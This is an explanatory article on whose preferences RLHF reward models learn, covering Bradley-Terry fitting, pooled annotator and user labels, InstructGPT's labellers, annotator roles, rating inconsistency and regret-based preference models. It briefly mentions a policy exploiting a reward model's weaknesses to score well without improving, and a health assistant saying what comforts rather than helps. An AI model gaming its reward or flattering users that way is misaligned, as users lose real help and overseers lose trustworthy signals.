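# Whose preferences should a reward model learn: trained annotators or end users?

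## How human judgments become a reward, and where the choice of judge enters

A reward model is a learned function that scores something an AI system has produced, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement. Developers build one when they cannot write a formula for what they want. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a comfortable car ride, but most people can compare two of them and tell which was better. The developer collects many such judgments, fits the reward model to them, and then trains the system to score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became famous through ChatGPT, though some of the early work dealt with simulated robots.

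The judgments can come from annotators, whom the developer recruits and instructs to judge outputs, or from end users, the people the finished system serves. End users might be a chatbot's user, a car's passenger, or the wearer of a prosthetic leg. The two groups may want different things, but a standard reward model gives each output a single score. Whose preferences it should learn depends partly on the factual question of who judges more accurately and consistently, and partly on who is entitled to decide.

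In an invented example, a company is building a robot arm that hands objects to people who have trouble reaching for them. The arm can hand over a cup fast or slowly. Annotators, who watch both versions on video, prefer the fast one 80% of the time, while the people who will take the cup prefer it 30% of the time.

### Choosing, instructing and asking the judges

The developer first chooses the judges. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that professional workforces do the judging for the most popular language models. A developer usually signs a contract with a data vendor and receives the judgments in weekly batches; a small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. Other AI models now supply some of the judgments too. Lambert reports that academic work finds these synthetic preferences comparable to human ones, but the leading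 companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Applications can also collect judgments from end users, either by showing them two answers and asking which is better or by putting a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under a single answer.

The vendor and developer then agree on long instructions that set priorities and settle corner cases. These matter because an instruction can replace the judge's own taste. If the robot company tells its annotators to prefer whichever handover finishes sooner, their 80% reflects the company's view of speed and hardly anything about the annotators. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) asked whether paid workers follow their instructions or their "innate values", and whether labels from a workplace carry over to the people who later use the system. The current edition of the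 textbook still lists both questions as open.

The judges then compare outputs two at a time. A preference pair consists of the two outputs and a record of which one the judge preferred. Some developers let judges mark how strongly they prefer an output, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice between the two before training. If a user prefers a slow handover because she fears a fast one will spill hot tea on her, her choice then counts the same as that of an annotator who mildly prefers a fast one. The preferred output may also be bad, if the judge thought the other was worse.

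### Fitting the scores

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \mathrm{logistic}\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

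Here *x* is the prompt, the request both answers respond to, and *r* is the reward. The logistic function converts any gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

For text, the reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that puts out a single number. Training adjusts its parameters, θ, so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where *y*<sub>c</sub> is the chosen answer and *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one:

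$$L(\theta) = -\log \mathrm{logistic}\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily the further the rejected answer scores above the chosen one.

If 80 of 100 annotator judgments of the handover favour fast, and *d* is the reward of fast minus the reward of slow, the total loss is −80 log logistic(*d*) − 20 log logistic(−*d*). Raising *d* reduces the first term and increases the second, and the total is smallest where logistic(*d*) equals 0.8, so *d* = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The same calculation for the end users gives *d* = ln(0.3/0.7) = ln(3/7), or about −0.85. The robot, the two movements and the loss function are unchanged, but the slow movement now has the higher reward.

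Only the difference between the two scores matters, since adding 100 to both would leave every probability unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, conclude that paired comparisons can reveal only relative rewards. They also point out that the formula, by using a single *r*, assumes all judges share the same preferences.

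### Robots, and the contractors of 2017

A robot's behaviour unfolds over time, so its judges compare trajectory segments, which are short stretches of behaviour on video. The reward model scores each moment, and the score of a segment is the sum over its moments. With *o*<sub>t</sub> for what the robot observes at step *t* and *a*<sub>t</sub> for what it does:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\Big)$$

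In the annotators' version of the example, the rewards for the moments of the fast handover must add up to 1.39 more than those for the slow one. A single pair cannot show whether the difference comes from the swing of the arm or the release of the cup, so comparisons of other clips are needed. Summing assumes that people judge a segment by its total reward. A rival model assumes they judge it by regret, meaning how far the robot's choices fell short of the best ones available. The sum is still in use. *RENEW* (2026), which applies human preferences to a robot's learned simulation of its surroundings, presents the standard method in this form and records a tie as half a vote for each side.

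The formula for segments comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind that applied the method to modern neural networks. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward.

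Contractors gave most of the labels. They knew neither the simulated environments nor the algorithm, worked from a description of one or two sentences per task, and took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. Because time was short, one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the new behaviours, which had no existing reward function to copy. The best known of these is a backflip, which a one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The people who ran the experiment therefore decided what counted as a good backflip.

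The instruction sheet shows that the contractors' own taste had little to do with the rest. In the driving game Enduro, the better clip was the one in which the car passed more of the others. In a variant of the game, the car was supposed to stay level with the others, so a clip full of overtaking counted as worse. The robots were simulated, so they had no end users to consult. Christiano and colleagues did run into a limit of judging from video. They removed the standard robot tasks' penalty for large torques, the twisting forces in the joints, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque, though someone holding the same cup as a robot might well feel it.

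### Two groups in one pool

Suppose the robot company tries to be fair by collecting half its labels from annotators and half from end users. Of the combined labels, 55% favour the fast handover, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The fast handover gets the higher reward, even though the end users, who receive the cup, chose the slow one 70% of the time.

If annotators supply a share *s* of the labels, the share of choices for the fast handover is 0.8*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*). This reaches one half when *s* is 40%, so the fast handover has the higher reward above that share and the slow one has it below. Annotators are easy to hire in bulk and users with limited reach are hard to recruit, so the recruitment budget can determine which handover has the higher reward without anyone at the company deciding that annotators outrank users, or noticing the effect.

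Pooling people's judgments works like a vote when there are two options, but is less intuitive with three or more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to people who disagree ranks options by Borda count, which is the average probability that a judge prefers an option to another. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the theorem to trajectories, which extends it to robots.

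Suppose the judges can also choose a handover at medium speed. Of every 100 judges, 60 rank fast first, medium second and slow last, while the other 40 rank medium first, slow second and fast last. Fast beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Medium beats fast 40% of the time and slow every time, so its Borda count is the average, 0.7. Medium therefore gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers fast. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That may benefit a divided public, provided the compromise is among the options shown to the judges.

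### How training magnifies the gap

A gap of 0.20 sounds like a mild preference that ought to produce mildly different behaviour. It need not. In the last step the developer trains a policy, the rule by which the robot or chatbot chooses what to do, to achieve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for departing from the starting policy π<sub>0</sub>. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the probabilities have moved, and the weight β sets how strongly that change is penalized. Developers use the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. As Liu and colleagues explain, a policy free to drift can exploit the model's weaknesses and score well without getting any better.

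This problem has an exact solution. The trained policy gives each option its starting probability multiplied by *e*<sup>r/β</sup>, rescaled so that everything adds up to one. For the handover,

$$\frac{\pi(\text{fast})}{\pi(\text{slow})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{fast})}{\pi_0(\text{slow})} \times e^{d/\beta}$$

Dividing by β magnifies the reward gap. If β is 0.2 and the robot starts out as likely to move fast as slowly, this multiplies the gap by five inside the exponential, and the annotators' odds of 4 to 1 become 4<sup>5</sup> to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

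| Who supplies the labels | Choices for fast | Reward gap (fast minus slow) | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 80% | 1.39 | fast, 1024 to 1 |
| End users | 30% | −0.85 | slow, 69 to 1 |
| Half and half | 55% | 0.20 | fast, 2.7 to 1 |

A fifth of the annotators' choices went to the slow handover, but a robot trained on those choices performs it only about once in a thousand handovers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves the result for any two options and any split of opinion, and concludes that RLHF vastly overrepresents the majority. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so the choice of judge still matters when there is no separate reward model.

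The weight of the penalty makes a large difference. At β = 1, the indifferent robot would move fast 80% of the time, exactly matching the annotators' choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the option with the highest score. Even the pooled gap of 0.20 would then make the robot always move fast.

The result also depends on the starting policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines starting policies that favour one answer 99 to 1, and finds that this lean can persist through training and wipe out minority opinion. If the arm had started out favouring slow movement 99 to 1, training on the annotators' labels would bring it only to about 10 to 1 for fast, and training on the pooled labels would leave it at 36 to 1 for slow. A chatbot's starting policy usually comes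 from training on example answers that people wrote, so those writers also influence the result.

The pooled gap of 0.20 may make the method look better than it is. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the gaps reward models gave to pairs on which annotators disagreed were about as wide as those for pairs with high agreement, even after training on every annotator's label. A real reward model generalises from scattered judgments of many different outputs, and it can fail to reflect a split in opinion. If the pooled gap were closer to 1.39, the compromise in the table's last row would disappear.

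### Why the judges disagree

The 80% and 30% figures show that the groups differ, but not why. They may want different things. An annotator who will never meet the robot may like a task that is over quickly, while a person with a weak grip may want time to close her fingers. If both saw the handover correctly and answered with care, neither is mistaken, and more information would not make them agree. A developer who picks between them is deciding whose wishes count, so it matters whether annotators are there to apply the developer's view, to report on a fact, or to exercise a right to decide.

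Users and annotators may also know different things. Perhaps the users prefer slow because they believe the fast arm drops cups, when the company's tests show that it never does. Or perhaps the annotators prefer fast because video hides the jolt at the moment of release. Either group may know more, or neither may know enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a chatbot labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The company can test for such differences by showing users the drop rates, letting annotators hold the cup, and asking both groups again. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

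Finally, the groups may differ in how carefully they answer. Annotators tire after hundreds of pairs, and users tap any button to dismiss the question. Random answers pull a group's split towards 50-50, which reduces its influence. Suppose the end users' preferences stay the same, but half of their answers are random taps. Their 30% for fast becomes 40%, the gap in the half-and-half pool doubles to 0.41, and annotators now need to supply only 25% of the labels, instead of 40%, to tip the reward towards fast.

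Statisticians have ways to correct for this. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a reliability number for each annotator, so that a higher number means the person's choices follow the underlying reward more closely. They add that one number per person is crude, since the same person can be reliable on some questions and poor on others. The choice of judge matters here because these models still assume one true reward that everyone is trying to report. If annotators dominate the pool, an end user who steadily prefers slow can look like a person who keeps getting the answer wrong, and the correction would discount a real preference as noise. Fitting separate rewards for separate groups avoids that mistake but requires deciding who belongs to which group.

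### People who are never asked

Affected third parties are people who bear the effects of a system without judging or using it, such as a pedestrian near a self-driving car or a nurse who works beside the robot arm all day and has to keep clear of it. If nurses chose the fast handover only 10% of the time, and annotators, users and nurses each supplied a third of the labels, 40% of the choices would favour fast. The gap would be −0.41, and the trained arm would move slowly by odds of 7.6 to 1. With the nurses left out, the same arm favours fast by 2.7 to 1, and the loss function has no term that accounts for their absence.

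The company could recruit nurses as judges, instruct its annotators to mark down any handover in which the arm swings close to a bystander, or leave the reward unchanged and cap the arm's speed whenever someone stands nearby. Lambert and colleagues hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. Asking only the end users would not meet that responsibility, because the person reaching for the cup may never see who is standing behind the arm.

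## InstructGPT: hired labellers who apply the developer's instructions

InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 with a reward model fitted to the judgments of people the company had hired and instructed. It started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet and often continued a prompt instead of answering it. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. OpenAI used a similar procedure for ChatGPT later the same year. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) records whom the company hired, what it told them and how often they agreed with one another.

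### Screening and instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers in material that the researchers had also labelled. They wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these replies out of seven. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

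The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with their own judgments 75% of the time on the flagging and the rankings, and who scored six out of seven for writing. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. But a candidate who regularly preferred different answers from the researchers was unlikely to be hired, even if she had good reasons.

Labellers then went through onboarding, received written instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When labelling training data, they had to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluations, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later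 work. InstructGPT therefore followed most user requests, including harmful ones. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The researchers also told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and this smaller instruction seems to have affected InstructGPT's answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging from labellers who were following instructions. A user who asked about the pumpkin would probably have preferred a plain answer.

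### Customers' questions and labellers' verdicts

For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. To save money, OpenAI collected only one labeller's judgement for most comparisons.

Customers supplied about 80% of the prompts on which OpenAI trained the reward model (26,584 of 33,207). They had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, where a notice told them that OpenAI might use their data for training. Labellers wrote the remaining prompts. The reward model therefore learned what labellers considered a good answer to questions that came mostly from customers.

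The labellers had to guess what users wanted. A customer who asks for a description of a scented candle may need 20 words for a label or a page for a website, but the labeller sees only the request. OpenAI told labellers to infer the intent as best they could and skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The procedure had no step for asking the user, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading could differ from what the user meant.

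Early in the InstructGPT project, labellers recorded whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use it. The researchers switched to narrower questions that labellers could answer from the text alone, such as whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant or whether it denigrated a protected class.

### Agreement among hired judges

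The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. For comparison, two people drawn at random from the robot-arm annotators, 80% of whom prefer the fast handover, would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and kept their labels out of the training data. These held-out labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening had not made the training labellers unusually like-minded. The held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. In another test, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in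 those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers in the fifth group with 69.6%.

The small drop suggests that the reward model had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared, with few personal quirks. But every judge in these tests was a contractor assessing responses to someone else's prompt. Labellers also made the comparison behind InstructGPT's best-known result, preferring its largest version to GPT-3 85% of the time. The experiments show that one group of annotators can stand in for another, but not whether either can stand in for users. Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out test preliminary and ask for work on broader groups of users.

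*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* discusses whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The first group was the labellers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who returned a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The researchers also shaped the model by writing the instructions and settling edge cases, and OpenAI did so through them. Customers had some influence through their prompts. But many customers were building products for other people, and a company that wants its users to spend more time on its platform may not want what those users want. The customers were also not typical of the public, since OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

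Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they consider it impossible to satisfy everyone at once. When a text mainly affects a minority, they suggest giving more weight to labellers from that minority.

### Extension, evidence and authority

This account describes whose preferences the reward model learned but gives little reason why those preferences should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgment can play.

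Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' view to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think a label is wrong, they have no reason to keep it. Under *evidence*, annotators inform the designers about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or the views of a community (do people find this joke offensive?). Designers who ignore good evidence are irrational, even if they disagree with it. Under *authority*, annotators have a right to decide because of who they are, so their judgment binds the designers whether or not it is correct. Coyne does not think a lone contractor has such a right. A group could acquire the right if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions, which would make the group a kind of "mini-legislature".

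Each role calls for a different way of running the work, as Coyne sets out:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or for agreement among annotators | Majority verdict; treat dissent as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | For agreement among annotators | Usually a majority verdict |
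| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Without expecting agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Without expecting agreement | By a fair rule; majority voting is the usual starting point |

The 75% criterion makes sense in the first row but would be absurd in the last, where it would mean expelling legislators who vote against the government. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, though the signals are mixed. Asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise treats them as sources of evidence. Telling labellers to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them unsure whether to apply the company's idea of harm, their own or the public's.

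The criticism is partly fair. Coyne allows that if designers want to follow someone else's standards, people who know those standards are the right ones to extend the designers' view. OpenAI wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which seems to fit that exception. The sentence about helpful, truthful and harmless answers comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which also define all three words and give rules for trading them off. Coyne also suggests that unclear roles may help explain why annotators often disagree. Yet OpenAI's researchers, who presumably knew their own policy, agreed with each other about summaries no more often than the labellers did about answers.

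Coyne sees a more serious danger, which is that a company may present its annotators as experts or public representatives while keeping control of the result. The annotators then seem responsible for harmful answers they never had the power to prevent. OpenAI avoided this in 2022 by stating that the model followed its researchers' preferences.

The scheme doesn't fully account for end users. The authority Coyne describes comes from representing the general population, so it would go to a sample of the public. Someone who wears a prosthetic leg has a more direct claim to decide how it moves because it is part of her daily life, and that claim doesn't depend on her representing anyone.

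### Different judges for different qualities

Coyne recommends splitting quality into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. The company may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because no fact settles the matter and the company owns the product. People with the relevant knowledge should judge medical dosages, and a representative sample should judge whether quoting an offensive song lyric is acceptable. Whether a chatbot should tell users who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer is a matter for authority, because Coyne argues that a policy of refusing to state the result needs democratic input, even though the result is a fact.

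The case is strongest where the roles require different people. A panel of pharmacists is not a sample of the public, and screening either group for agreement with the company would remove the independence that made it useful. Coyne also cites experiments in which rating each aspect of an answer separately worked better than giving a single overall rating.

But a policy needs one reward, so someone has to combine the scores. Coyne gives no rule for this, and replies that a single overall label also hides a weighting. That is true, though separate reward models can introduce a weighting that nobody intended. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores grows with the judges' agreement. Suppose 95% of pharmacists prefer answer A for accuracy, which gives a gap of ln 19, or 2.94. Suppose also that 60% of a public sample prefer answer B as less offensive, which gives a gap of ln 1.5,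 or 0.41. If the developer adds the scores, accuracy counts about seven times as much as offensiveness, only because the pharmacists agree with each other more.

The developer can rescale the scores, but must then decide how much offence a given gain in accuracy justifies. It also decides which questions count as factual and which as political, and therefore which panel judges them. Coyne accepts that we can also ask whether these decisions call for extension, evidence or authority. Separate processes would improve the judgments a developer collects, but the developer would still make the final decisions unless it gave up that power as well.

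### Labels without a preference behind them

Annotators in any role need a judgment to give, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often have none. Political scientists found in the 1960s that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same survey question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues call a response with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording the question changes the preference.

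Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

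One PRISM participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator scored a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, and a reworded version of the same request 0. The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to identical answers, and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes. They had picked these cases because the scores differed, so the percentage describes only those 44.

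When they then removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this as a shift of over 13 points caused by filtering, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points. Either way, the less consistent annotators gave more lenient ratings, so their inconsistency does not cancel out like random error, and a reward model that trusts all annotators equally would learn a more lenient standard.

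Filtering for consistency may select strict raters, whether or not they have thought harder, because a person who rates every dangerous prompt 100 never contradicts herself. The slider may also exaggerate inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. PRISM participants saw up to four answers at once at the start of a conversation, so a greeting's score might have depended on the greetings beside it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be an easier task, and leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

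### Whether users would be steadier

PRISM partly answers this, because its participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues paid them £9 an hour and asked for six conversations each, so they fall somewhere between annotators and end users. Their ratings still wavered, so the problem also arises when people judge answers to their own questions. The survey respondents of the 1960s were ordinary citizens, too.

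Users have the advantage of wanting something from the chatbot, while labellers may be grading exchanges that few people would start unasked, such as three greetings in a row. A person who needs a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, so her verdict should be fairly stable. She has much less to go on when judging whether an answer was politically neutral, and nobody is paying her to think it over. User feedback is therefore likely to be steadier on results that people can check, but there is little reason to expect this on contested values.

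A steady preference can also be a poor guide. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Other researchers have tried training respondents before asking for their preferences.

### When annotators disagree with each other

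*Diverging Preferences* examines disagreement between annotators, rather than inconsistency within one annotator, using two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. The annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and linked more than three quarters of the disagreements to matters of taste or to vague prompts. Length was the most common cause. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and either answer could be better, depending on the reader. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, so some apparent differences of taste may instead be the inconsistency within individual annotators that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

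Ordinary reward models score the two answers in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in other pairs, so the size of the gap doesn't help identify disputed pairs. As a detector, the gap scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Models that predict a spread of scores for each answer did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but still weren't reliable detectors. They were about as accurate as ordinary models at predicting which answer people preferred.

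Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Beyond the Binary* that reward models trained on annotators' either-or choices correlate only weakly with the preferences of users as a whole where people are likely to disagree. Adding artificial judgments that estimate this disagreement improved the match with users' preferences.

In 2022, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so it could not have told whether a given label reflected a widely shared view, a minority taste or a mistake. Telling these apart requires several labellers to judge each pair, and some of them to judge the same pair twice.

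### A small workforce and a large public

The fear that a few paid people will set the values of a system used by millions is sometimes called the "tyranny of the crowdworker". The phrase overstates the power of InstructGPT's labellers, who had to agree with the researchers to be hired and then followed their instructions. It fits better where a developer lets annotators judge by their own standards.

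The choice of people can matter when they get no guidelines on what makes a good answer. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave participants none, and the ranking of the 21 models depended on who was asked. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants counted, and Mistral 7B, from a French company, rose seven places among participants from Africa.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 10 to 100 participants, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Panels of 100 American men served the US sample less well than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the US sample as a whole but left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who checked only average satisfaction would have missed.

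A representative panel does not remove the conflict. In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. PRISM's participants were far more varied than OpenAI's 40 labellers, but they were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and Kirk and colleagues note that their incentives may differ from those of the wider population.

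### Written rules and AI judges in 2026

Developers now publish much longer statements of what they want than the instructions OpenAI gave its labellers. OpenAI first published its own, the Model Spec, in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow this document and tests them against it. The Model Spec therefore serves at least part of the same purpose as the old instructions, because it defines good behaviour before anyone judges an answer. It deliberately leaves out training methods, so outsiders cannot tell from it which human or AI judges use it.

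Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final changes. Public comments have led to many revisions but do not bind the company. In Coyne's terms, the public supplies evidence, and judges who apply the Spec perform extension.

The Spec also gives users power by letting them change many defaults, though it contains some rules that nobody can override. A user can shift the model's tone just by how she writes, but she must give an explicit instruction to change its standard of truthfulness. Coyne would let the company decide about style because it owns the product. OpenAI instead sets a default style and lets users change it, so it matters less whose taste in tone the reward model learned.

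The model still has to work out what the user wants, as the labellers did in 2022. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also adds a section on understanding a person's intentions from past conversations and other context, which labellers who saw only a prompt did not have.

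Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Such examples would be a weakness in any instructions for judges, who need guidance most when a case is hard.

The judge may now be a language model instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Coyne reports that in early studies AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, at much lower cost. It is harder to establish how far AI has replaced hired annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues write that AI judges "increasingly replace human evaluators" but give no figures.

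An AI judge can also clearly favour one response when human annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tested a judge that picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. These tests date from 2024, and newer models may be better at recognising when the public is divided. OpenAI writes that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. Under Constitutional AI, the people who write the principles make many of those choices, and they need not be the developer's staff. Coyne describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to represent the public selects the principles and a language model applies them.

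## Experiments on training people before they give preferences

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers which qualities to reward. Developers can also teach people how to compare two behaviours, which matters most for robots and other systems that act over many steps. Every formula for fitting a reward includes an assumption about how people turn what they want into a choice between two behaviours. If they choose in some other way, the fitted reward can be wrong even when everyone answers carefully. Researchers often look for a formula that describes people's choices better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to bring people's answers closer to the formula in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

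### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

The standard formula, also known as the partial-return model, compares clips by their *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in each clip.

Its rival, the *regret* model, compares how far each clip falls short of the best course. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest total reward still obtainable from situation *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) the highest total obtainable after taking action *a* there. The regret of an action is the difference between the two, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its actions:

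$$\mathrm{regret}(A) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\mathrm{regret}(B) - \mathrm{regret}(A)\big)$$

When every action has a certain result, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t^A + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the best final score still possible after the clip, so regret is the number of points that became impossible to earn during the clip.

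Suppose a delivery van on a grid is six moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point and can be collected only once, and arriving adds 50. The best possible score from this position is 44. In one clip, the van drives three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on each. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the destination.

| | Coin route | Direct route |
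|---|---|---|
| Score during the clip (partial return) | 0 | −3 |
| Best score from there on | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 44 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial-return model | 95% | 5% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret model | 5% | 95% |

The two models would agree if both clips started in the same place and ran until the delivery was over, because nothing would be left to gain or lose. They also disagree when luck is involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery has a better partial return than losing it, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

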